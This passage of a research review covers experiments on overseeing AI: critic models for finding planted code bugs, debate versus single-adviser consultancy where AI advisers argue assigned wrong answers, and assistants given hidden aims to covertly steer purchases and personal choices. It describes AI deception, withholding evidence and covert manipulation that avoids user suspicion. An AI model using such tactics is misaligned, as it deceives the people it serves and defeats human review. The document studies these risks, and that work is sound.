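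This problem arises partly because a longer critique is more likely to mention the real error but also more likely to include a spurious one. OpenAI's researchers wrote a search procedure that generates several critiques and chooses between them by quality score and length. They could make the critic more thorough or more cautious by changing the weight on length, but they did not know which setting would be best for training. The best setting presumably depends on how much harm an error would do. A reviewer of medical software has more reason to investigate false alarms than a reviewer of a computer game.

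Saunders and colleagues found a similar benefit with less trouble from invalid criticism. Their assisted reviewers saw eight critiques from a model, each with a score for how helpful it was likely to be, and clicked on the ones they wanted to use. These reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for reviewers without help. Given the standard errors, the 18-point difference could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 32 points. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques to be valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers, so people weren't simply copying whatever the model offered.

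Even with help, the reviewers missed more than half of the flaws. The critic may have detected some of these without being able to explain them. In separate tests, the researchers asked models to judge whether a summary was flawed and to say what was wrong with it. They found no clear sign that the gap between these two abilities was smaller in larger models. A model that can detect a flaw but can't explain it isn't much use to a reviewer, who would have to trust its judgment.

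### Answers that a reviewer had called flawless

In one check, OpenAI used CriticGPT to look for errors that a contractor had already missed. The researchers ran it on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first contractor had called flawless.

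The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they do not show that the critic made people four times better at finding errors. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem, while the 6% comes from second ratings without that selection. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of the answers rated flawless, it would have helped people find serious problems in 6% of those answers, the same share that people found alone. The critic would still have been useful for choosing which answers to recheck, because a contractor would have needed to reread only a quarter of them.

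The 24% also depends on the judgment of contractors who had just read a criticism and might have been too ready to agree with it. These answers had no planted error, so there was no ground truth to check that judgment against.

OpenAI ran a stricter experiment with competition programming problems, where automatic tests establish which programs are correct. Contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Some also saw critiques of both solutions. The critiques did not help significantly, and the contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder.

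When McAleese and colleagues scored people directly on whether they chose the right program, any benefit from the critic was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that the critic was outmatched. The problems were so hard that ChatGPT rarely solved them, so the researchers had generated many attempts to get enough correct ones, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The experiment also used an early version of CriticGPT, without the search procedure. More computing power for the critic might change the result, but the experiment is a reason for caution about the critic's success on planted bugs.

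OpenAI has since moved on from CriticGPT. A later post on OpenAI's alignment blog calls it a design for simpler tasks that "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The post describes a newer code reviewer, based on GPT-5.1-Codex, that can look through all of a project's files and run code. Developers can tell it to report only the most certain and critical problems or to share as many findings as possible, so they still have to trade missed bugs against false alarms, though the newer model does better on both. The 2024 results for a GPT-4 critic are therefore a poor guide to current AI reviewers. The results for human reviewers should have aged better, because people haven't improved the way the models have.

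### Planted and natural errors

Planting a bug gives reviewers a known error to judge critiques against. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code was better. They agreed much more when they had the description of a known bug to refer to. Without the planted bugs, OpenAI's researchers couldn't train a good critic with the computing power they had. But a bug invented by a contractor may differ from a model's own mistakes in ways that affect how often people miss it.

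McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with natural ones from ChatGPT's training data. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average. They were also a different mix of errors from those the model makes by itself. Experiments with planted bugs therefore seem to exaggerate how often reviewers miss a model's own mistakes.

However, the natural set contained only bugs that a previous contractor had already noticed and described. It left out any natural bugs that everybody had overlooked, which are the ones that do the damage. So the comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that planted bugs are harder to find than natural bugs that someone has already found, but it can't show that they are harder to find than ChatGPT's mistakes in general. The second look at answers rated flawless suggests that some serious natural errors do get past a first reviewer, although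 it doesn't show how many.

The choice of bugs also affects the comparison between people and AI. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural ones. Part of this drop must come from selecting natural bugs that a person could catch. Part of it probably comes from CriticGPT's training, which was mostly on planted bugs. It learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. A company that tests its critic only on planted bugs will overestimate how much the critic helps with natural ones.

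The method would be flawed if a contractor's edit left an obvious trace, such as an odd change of style, that let reviewers find the bug without understanding the code. To test for this, the researchers trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, which suggests that there was no simple giveaway.

The more serious limitation is the kind of bug contractors could plant. The code in the training data was short, with answers averaging fewer than 400 tokens, and the contractors described each bug as a single problem in a particular place. OpenAI acknowledges that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. For example, two functions may each look correct but make different assumptions about the same data. The catch rates for people and critics don't cover such errors, and people would probably do worse on them.

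How an error came to be hard to see also matters for the oversight of AI systems. A contractor can guess what a reviewer will overlook, but OpenAI's researchers didn't need to guess. They generated many programs for competition problems and found that they could assemble a set in which people had trouble telling correct programs from incorrect ones. No person wrote those errors or had to know why they were convincing. Training on human approval, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, can also select for errors that people find convincing.

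Natural errors are also difficult to use as a test of reviewers, because someone has to decide what counts as an error. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) illustrates this with more recent AI systems. SWE-bench is a benchmark that gives AI models real problems from open-source software projects and grades their solutions with automatic tests. The researchers asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, whether they would accept AI-written solutions that had passed these tests. The maintainers rejected many of them.

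Unlike some of OpenAI's contractors, these maintainers knew the software. They objected to things that tests don't measure, such as poor code quality and failure to follow a project's conventions. The researchers believe that better prompting could fix many of these problems, and note that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually get feedback and try again. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the benchmark's own reference solutions, so a rejection doesn't prove that a solution was wrong.

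The maintainers' decisions show that expert reviewers can be stricter than automatic tests, but they don't provide a false acceptance rate. To measure one, the researchers would have had to give the maintainers some solutions with a serious hidden fault and know where each fault was, which is a reason to plant errors.

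## Advisers assigned to argue for a wrong answer

Michael and colleagues compared consultancy, in which the judge has only one adviser, with debate, in which a second adviser defends the other answer. Consultancy is closer to how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

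### The reading task

The best-known experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone got right with unlimited time. They cut each question down to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge is little help with fiction, and nearly all judges initially gave each answer a probability close to 50%.

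A consultancy session goes like this:

1. The judge, who can't see the story, reads the question and both answers and states how likely each one is.
2. The consultant, who has the story, argues for one answer in up to 1,500 characters. Up to 500 of these can be quotations, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are genuine.
3. The judge asks questions or raises objections and gives new probabilities, which the consultant can see.
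4. They repeat the last two steps until the judge decides to stop, at a small cost in points for each extra round.

In a debate, both advisers write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns to respond. Each can write half as much as a consultant, so the judge has about the same amount to read per round in either format. The software holds back the first speech until the second is ready, because dishonest debaters often take longer and the delay would reveal which debater is dishonest.

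Advisers earned more points when the judge's final probability for their answer was higher, whether the answer was right or wrong. Most of the human advisers were students from New York University's debate team, so they had practice defending positions they hadn't chosen.

### Why a lone adviser is hard to check

A consultant can mislead the judge using only genuine quotations. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, give an example about an alien ship whose main concern is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending it accurately quoted a line about the masters' displeasure if the passengers arrived damaged, then argued that such a requirement was typical of bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but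 no quotation can prove that, so a judge who hasn't read the story would have to trust someone else's claim about it.

Asking the consultant for evidence against its own answer may not help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that if the consultant provides none, the judge can't easily tell whether no such evidence exists or the consultant is hiding it.

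Suppose an honest consultant never has any contrary evidence to show, and a dishonest one accidentally reveals some in a quarter of sessions. A judge who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance the consultant is honest, and sees no contrary evidence, should raise that probability only to 57%. If dishonest consultants never reveal any, the judge should stay at 50%, no matter how many questions she has asked.

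A second adviser changes this because they have also read the story and benefit from producing the missing quotation. If the opponent doesn't challenge a claim, that is some evidence that the claim is true. Michael and colleagues suspect this is why their debaters relied less on quotations than their consultants did. Debates also took fewer rounds than consultancies, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0.

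### People lied better than GPT-4

With human advisers, judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Judges accepted the wrong answer in 40% of sessions with dishonest consultants. If about half the consultants were honest, judges must have accepted the correct answer in roughly 88% of the honest consultants' sessions.

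Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24 points after the deductions for extra rounds. A judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, so by this measure the conversations lowered the average score. Accuracy was still well above chance, but the points lost to overconfident mistakes and long sessions outweighed the gains.

Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 as the adviser. Judges were right in 87% of sessions with a dishonest AI adviser and in 74% with an honest one. They therefore accepted only 13% of the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected about a quarter of its correct ones.

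The researchers attribute the result to GPT-4 lying badly. A judge who caught it in a clumsy lie, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, had a strong sign that it was defending the wrong one. An honest consultant gave no equally clear sign of honesty, so the judge could still doubt it. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar. It was also a poor advocate in general, using less than half as many quotations per round as the human advisers and often repeating earlier ones.

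With only 76 AI consultancies, the 13-point difference between honest and dishonest ones could be due to chance. The difference between human and AI liars is harder to attribute to chance, since people succeeded about three times as often. GPT-4's 13% is therefore a poor reason to feel reassured about AI deception. It came from one model with one set of prompts, and the students had already shown that a better liar could succeed much more often on the same task.

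The experiment was small, with nineteen people doing all the arguing and judging. The researchers added the consultancies months after the debates had begun, so the judges may have had different amounts of practice. The researchers' checks for such differences supported the main result.

### What went wrong when judges made mistakes

Khan and colleagues made their AI advisers more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers kept 21 paid judges who had agreed with their fellow judges and explained their decisions well during training. These judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions.

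Judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. People who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong about 40% of the time, so judges were more accurate with a consultant than without one, even though consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. The 22% averages over honest and dishonest consultants. Judges did worse with dishonest ones, so they must have accepted the wrong answer more than 22% of the time when a consultant argued for it, and up to about 44% if every mistake involved a dishonest consultant.

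The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 mistakes and labelled the causes. Some mistakes had more than one.

| Cause of the mistake | Share of consultancy mistakes | Share of debate mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | Not applicable |
| Judge went along with a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | Not applicable |
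| Judge misread something or overlooked evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Adviser with the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Adviser with the right answer didn't respond properly to the opponent | Not applicable | 26% |

Judges failed to extract the evidence five times as often as they trusted a consultant too readily. This was also the most common problem with human consultants, where Michael and colleagues found it in 52% of mistakes. Warning people not to trust the AI would address only a small part of the problem, because a more suspicious judge still wouldn't have the missing quotation and might reject honest advice more often.

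Letting judges question the advisers does not look like an easy remedy either. Khan and colleagues let judges ask questions in half of the set-ups they tested and gave them a finished transcript in the other half. Being able to ask questions made no difference to the judges' accuracy in debates, which surprised the researchers, since a judge knows best what she is unsure about.

The debate mistakes are more encouraging, because most of them came from the honest side choosing poor quotations. A better adviser should do this less often, but it should also be better at defending the wrong answer, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

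When Khan and colleagues made the advisers more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The results with human judges were similar. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which are weaker models than GPT-4-Turbo, were less able to mislead people as consultants, but people were also less accurate when judging their debates.

If this pattern holds, advisers become more dangerous alone and more useful in opposed pairs as they improve. But the experiment depended on quotations that the judge could trust. The researchers acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge couldn't tell which story was real.

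### Readers who could open the story

Two earlier experiments on the same kind of question found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with the whole story available. Some saw only the story, some also saw short quotations that writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw the story, the quotations and the writers' arguments. Quotations made people more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further.

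The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so the researchers wondered whether debate needs rebuttals to work. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues had professional writers attack the existing arguments, and gave 16 of their best judges five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw only the quotations and the story chose the wrong answer 17.5% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments and rebuttals were wrong 20.7% of the time, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the two groups made almost the same number of mistakes.

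These results don't contradict the later ones, because the comparisons are different. Michael and colleagues tested whether a judge who can't read the story does better with a debate than with a single adviser who lies half the time. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who can open the story and already has the best quotations for both answers. Such a reader has most of what a debate would bring out, so it is plausible that the arguments added little, especially since one of them was always misleading.

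The quotations may also explain most of the judges' accuracy in the later experiments. When Khan and colleagues removed the arguments and left only the quotations, their AI judge became more accurate, so the arguments had helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. But someone has to choose the quotations, and a dishonest consultant has no reason to include any that would expose it.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated the value of rebuttal from the value of hearing both sides. They showed a judge two consultants' speeches side by side, one for each answer, with neither responding to the other. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. The judge was an AI model that the researchers had trained on human decisions from the two earlier story experiments, so people might react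 differently. The result still suggests that a reviewer could get much of the benefit of debate by asking for the best case for the opposite answer.

### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge of real-world claims usually has some idea of what is true before the adviser begins. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They answered, spent three rounds with GPT-4o acting as either one consultant or two debaters, and answered again. The advisers could cite reference sources.

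Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Many judges in consultancy changed their minds, but they did so in both directions, so the changes mostly cancelled out. The paper counts sessions by whether the judge was right at first and whether the consultant argued for the right answer, so readers can calculate how many judges held the wrong answer before and after a dishonest consultant argued for it.

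| Judges facing a dishonest consultant | Held the wrong answer before | Held the wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 36% | 71% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 42% | 53% |
| All | 39% | 63% |

The false acceptance rate was therefore 63%, but 39% of the judges would have given the wrong answer anyway, so the consultant's effect was the other 24 points. In the story experiments, the judges had no opinion to start with, so every false acceptance came after the judge had heard only the consultant's side.

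Judges changed their minds more often when the AI consultant was right, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever it argued. A correct consultant persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong. Even so, 51% of the judges who had started out right gave up their answer after three rounds with a wrong consultant.

People with mainstream beliefs did worse against a dishonest consultant than sceptics. Perhaps they were more willing to accept an argument that cited scientific sources, but the experiment didn't test this. The difference may not be real, because the researchers found no significant effect of prior belief when they accounted for each person taking part in several sessions. In debates, each group gained about seven points.

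An opposing adviser helped judges who were already right keep their answer. Among mainstream judges, 22.9% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. But debate also gives judges who are wrong an adviser who agrees with them. An honest consultant corrected 75% of mistaken judges, whereas debate corrected 33% of the most confident and up to 62% of the others.

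Whether adding an opponent makes judges more accurate depends on how often the adviser is right. In this experiment, judges were right in 84% of sessions with an honest consultant, 37% of sessions with a dishonest one and 70% of debates. At these rates, judges would have been more accurate with a consultant than in a debate if the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. For the human advisers in the story experiment, that threshold is about 86%.

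These thresholds are rough, and they count all mistakes equally. Someone worried about an adviser that is nearly always right but lies when the stakes are high would still want the opponent, because averaging over mostly honest sessions obscures those rare lies.

Prior belief can't explain every failure to recognise a false argument. In a test from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), crowd-workers chose between a truthful answer to someone's misconception and a convincing one that agreed with it. The misconception belonged to an imagined user, so the convincing answer didn't flatter the workers themselves. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Five people judged each pair, seeing both answers together, as in a debate without rebuttals.

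### A stronger model, without the hidden story

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may be better at misleading people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser in experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about a development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

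Consultancy didn't improve judges' accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after, although they became more confident. If half the consultants were honest, judges followed wrong advice about as often as right advice. Debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%.

The task was also different, so this result can't simply be attributed to Opus 4.5 being better at lying than GPT-4. There was no hidden story and no software to verify quotations. The model's advantage was its knowledge and its skill at arguing, and a judge who suspected a lie had no text to check it against. This is more like asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject than the reading task is. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts had checked them.

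The evidence for debate is also weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. Judges in the debate group happened to start ten points behind those in the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. The reported percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so the debate group's nine-point lead in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from roughly 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate.

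Compared with the earlier experiments, though, a gap of nine points looks familiar.

| Adviser | Task | Final accuracy with one adviser | Final accuracy with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly student debaters | Hidden story | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | Hidden story | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, chosen for persuasiveness | Hidden story | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | COVID-19 claims | 60% | 70% |
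| Claude Opus 4.5 | Science and technology | 49% | 58% |

Judges' accuracy was about ten points higher with debate than with a single consultant in every case except GPT-4, whose dishonest consultants were so unconvincing that an opponent had little to add. Accuracy varied much more across cases than this gap did. It was highest where judges could rely on genuine quotations, which suggests that giving reviewers something to check matters at least as much as giving them a second adviser.

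Using more judges can also improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues raised it from 88% to between 95% and 98% by combining several people's decisions about the same debate and giving more weight to the confident ones. Carro and colleagues grouped their judges in a similar way and reached 65.3%, the best result in their human experiments. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate gave no improvement, so an organisation with three reviewers may do better to count their votes than to have them discuss the case. If a single consultant withheld evidence, though, all of its reviewers would still lack it.

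The human evidence on consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer about a story the judge can't read, still comes from experiments with student debaters and AI models from 2023. Those experiments give the clearest measures of how often judges accept a wrong answer from a single adviser. The finding that AI lies badly comes from the oldest of the models, and repeating the task with a current model, changing nothing else, would show whether AI still lies badly.

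## Assistants with a hidden aim that steer a person's choice

Judges in the consultancy experiments knew their adviser might be defending a wrong answer. Someone who asks an ordinary AI assistant which fitness tracker to buy expects it to help, and has no particular reason to think anyone has told it to promote a particular tracker.

An assistant steers a person when it influences their choice to serve an aim they don't know about. The person could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. For example, the assistant could promote the more expensive of two fitness trackers by accurately describing its sleep sensor without mentioning that the cheaper one has the same sensor.

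Hidden steering differs from open persuasion, such as a commissioned salesman's pitch, because the salesman's customers know he wants to change their minds and can discount what he tells them. It also differs from honest bad advice, which has no target. An assistant that misreads a product description could end up favouring any of the trackers, whereas a steering assistant's advice would change if someone gave it a different target. A user who sees one recommendation can't tell steering from an honest mistake, but the experimenter can because she wrote the assistant's instructions.

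The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers people evidence to weigh, from manipulation, which gets around their reasoning. It treats deception as a kind of manipulation. An assistant can pursue a hidden aim by either means, so an experimenter can test whether the aim alone is enough to sway people or whether the assistant also needs manipulative tactics. Developers have also set models to steer people's decisions in sabotage evaluations, which test whether a model could undermine the work it is supposed to help with.

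### Scoring influence and suspicion together

Researchers need to measure both how far the assistant shifted people's choices and how many people noticed the steering. Users who notice can ignore the assistant next time, warn others or complain to the company that runs it. An assistant that changes many choices but is noticed has therefore failed at covert steering, even if it has harmed the people whose choices it changed.

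In this invented example, 100 people talk to each of three assistants. Two have a hidden target, which nobody favours at the start.

| | Neutral assistant | Pushy assistant | Subtle assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the target | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| Suspected a hidden aim | 5 | 50 | 8 |
| Switched without suspecting anything | 19 | 25 | 42 |

The pushy assistant looks more dangerous if the researcher counts only switches, because it moved 40 more people than the neutral assistant did, while the subtle one moved 25 more than neutral. But the pushy assistant moved only 6 more people than neutral without making them suspicious, compared with 23 for the subtle one. These figures can't be worked out from the first two rows, because some people notice the push and switch anyway. The researcher has to record both whether each person switched and whether that person became suspicious.

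The neutral column provides a baseline, since some people would have switched without any steering and some will suspect an assistant with no hidden aim. If as many people suspected the neutral assistant as the subtle one, the suspicion would show only that people distrust AI in general.

Suspicion is hard to measure because asking about it gives people the idea. Some participants who are asked "Did you think the assistant had a hidden motive?" will say yes because the question makes it sound likely. If the researcher waits for them to bring it up, she will miss those who had doubts and kept quiet. Asking people who used a neutral assistant the same question would at least show how many say yes when there is no hidden motive.

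### Purchases and personal problems

Sabour and colleagues come closest to scoring both outcomes. Each participant in their experiment considered three purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or three personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. For each one, they rated four options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One option suited the situation and the other three were harmful. Among the purchases, for example, one product probably didn't exist and another had a subscription that eventually took it over budget.

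All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim, and the third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. After the experiment, participants described their impressions in their own words, and some brought up hidden motives without being asked.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful purchase | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | Switched to a harmful way of coping | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
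|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 0% | 12.8% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 13.2% | 42.3% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% | 41.5% | 9.7% |

The hidden aim raised the rate of harmful switches by about 30 percentage points for both kinds of decision. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim, which would make that increase 27 points instead of 33. The neutral assistant also moved people to the best purchase more often, in 31.7% of cases compared with about 5% for each of the other two.

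The neutral assistant's 28.3% rate of harmful switches is surprisingly high for an assistant meant to help. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may be the cause. Without the neutral group, a reader might have attributed all of the harmful switches to steering.

Giving the assistant a list of tactics didn't make harmful switches more common, but in the purchase scenarios, more than twice as many people mentioned a hidden motive when the assistant had the list. If the difference is real, the tactics made the assistant worse at covert steering. But with about 38 people per group, it works out to 11 people versus 5, which could be due to chance.

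The percentages also set a minimum for how much of the steering went unremarked. Even if everyone who mentioned a hidden motive had switched to a harmful purchase in all three situations, people who didn't mention one would still have made harmful switches in 48% of cases with the hidden aim alone, well above the neutral assistant's 28%. With the added tactics, the minimum falls to 31%, so nearly all of the extra switching could have come from people who had noticed something.

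Noticing a hidden motive didn't always stop people from finding the assistant helpful. In the purchase group with tactics, 78.9% of participants considered the assistant helpful and 28.9% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people must have done both.

### A larger test with slanted information as the control

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model than GPT-4o. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers gave two versions of Gemini a covert goal, such as moving people towards the riskier fund. They told one version not to deceive participants or make things up, and the other to use particular manipulative tactics.

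The control group read cards instead of talking to an AI. The cards also favoured one side, for example by presenting arguments as the views of financial analysts. The experiment therefore measures how much more a conversation moves people than one-sided reading does. Sabour and colleagues, by contrast, compared a steering assistant with one that was supposed to be neutral.

The table covers people who initially preferred the option that the AI or the cards argued against. It shows how many had switched options by the end, calculated from the paper's counts.

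| Topic | Slanted cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini with a covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini changed far more minds about investments than the cards did, even without instructions to use manipulative tactics. Adding those instructions made no significant difference to how many people changed sides on either public policy or investments. Two quite different experiments therefore suggest that an assistant with a hidden aim can steer people without being told which tactics to use. On supplements, only the version with tactics did better than the cards. The researchers suggest that the model's health safeguards may have made it duller to talk to, and that participants may have found the cards convincing because they looked like focus-group reviews.

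The researchers also used an AI judge to count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the other version, which had no such instructions. The count is rough, because the AI judge matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change people's minds, perhaps because people recognise these appeals as pressure.

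Akbulut and colleagues don't report a direct measure of suspicion, and the closest they come is a set of ratings out of 5 that participants gave after the conversation. In the investment experiments, where Gemini changed the most minds, participants gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that Gemini's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The statement was false, because Gemini's priority was the covert goal. In the supplement experiments, where Gemini had the least effect, the average ratings for this statement were 2.7 without tactics and 3.0 with them.

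That pattern would make sense if people resisted because they noticed the assistant's hidden aim. But participants also found the supplement conversations more repetitive and less knowledgeable, which could explain both the low ratings and the small effect. People can also think a chatbot is one-sided without suspecting that anyone told it to be. Nobody in these experiments rated a neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how low the ratings would have been without a hidden goal.

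### Quiz answers and false explanations

Two other experiments tested claims with a known answer, so they are closer to studies of AI assigned to be dishonest than to studies of AI steering a purchase. They are still useful here because they compare AI persuaders with human ones, and unexplained verdicts with explained ones.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Some took the quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a partner. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, and had private instructions to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they argued for.

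| Quiz-takers | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With a human partner | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone were 70.2% accurate, so Claude's wrong arguments lowered its partners' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as human persuasion did. Averaging Claude's two figures gives about 69%, almost the same as working alone, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that Claude had hardly influenced anyone.

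Claude wrote about five times as many words per chat as the human persuaders. It also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "completely", and persuaders who used more of these words had more success. This analysis wasn't preregistered, and the words may be a proxy for other features of Claude's style. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone and 57.8% when the model argued for wrong answers.

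The persuasion was only partly covert, because the researchers had told quiz-takers that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They didn't ask about suspicion, but the quiz-takers' behaviour suggests that it grew. Claude's success in persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question over the ten questions, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline. The human persuaders didn't become less effective with either kind of answer.

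Some people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They had followed Claude 72.6% of the time before this, and followed it 60.5% of the time afterwards. People who had the same experience with a human partner hardly changed, following their partner 60.0% of the time before and 59.1% afterwards.

This is encouraging, but the quiz made Claude easy to catch because it had to promote whichever answer the researchers assigned, however absurd. One question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong, and people would probably stop trusting a partner that argued for Lassie. An assistant could stay credible by giving good advice on nearly everything and steering users only where they were unsure.

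People may also trust a false verdict more if it comes with reasons. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI verdict and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation GPT-3 had written to support the verdict.

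A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72, apparently compared with a correct verdict. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

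The finding that explanations made wrong verdicts more convincing is stronger than the title's claim that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones do. The researchers hadn't preregistered the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations, and they measured how far each rating moved. If people's first ratings were already closer to the truth than to the falsehood, an honest explanation had less room to move them.

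The experiment also shows how much depends on correct ground truth. One of the paper's sample trivia items treats it as true that a plane's black box is black, while the explanation labelled deceptive gives the correct colour, orange. This may only be a mistake in the illustration, and it doesn't affect the results for news headlines.

Danry and colleagues found that people were less likely to believe a false headline when the reasons in a false explanation didn't logically support its verdict. A reviewer can check for this without knowing whether the reasons are true. The check wouldn't help much against an assistant that gives sound reasons for one option and leaves out the better reasons for another.

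The researchers told participants at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive, but they don't report whether anyone had suspected it. The experiment therefore measures how much the feedback influenced beliefs, but not how hidden that influence was.

### Consent, debriefing and low stakes

Researchers can't tell participants everything about a hidden aim beforehand and still test whether it stays hidden, so they usually describe the experiment in general terms and reveal the rest afterwards. Sabour and colleagues presented theirs as a study of personalised AI help with decisions. Akbulut and colleagues told people in the investment and supplement experiments that they were testing a new platform, and later debriefed them with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

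Participants still know they are in an experiment. Some may look for a trick, while others may assume a university or a large company wouldn't let an assistant mislead them. It isn't clear which effect is larger, or whether either matches how people treat an assistant they use every day.

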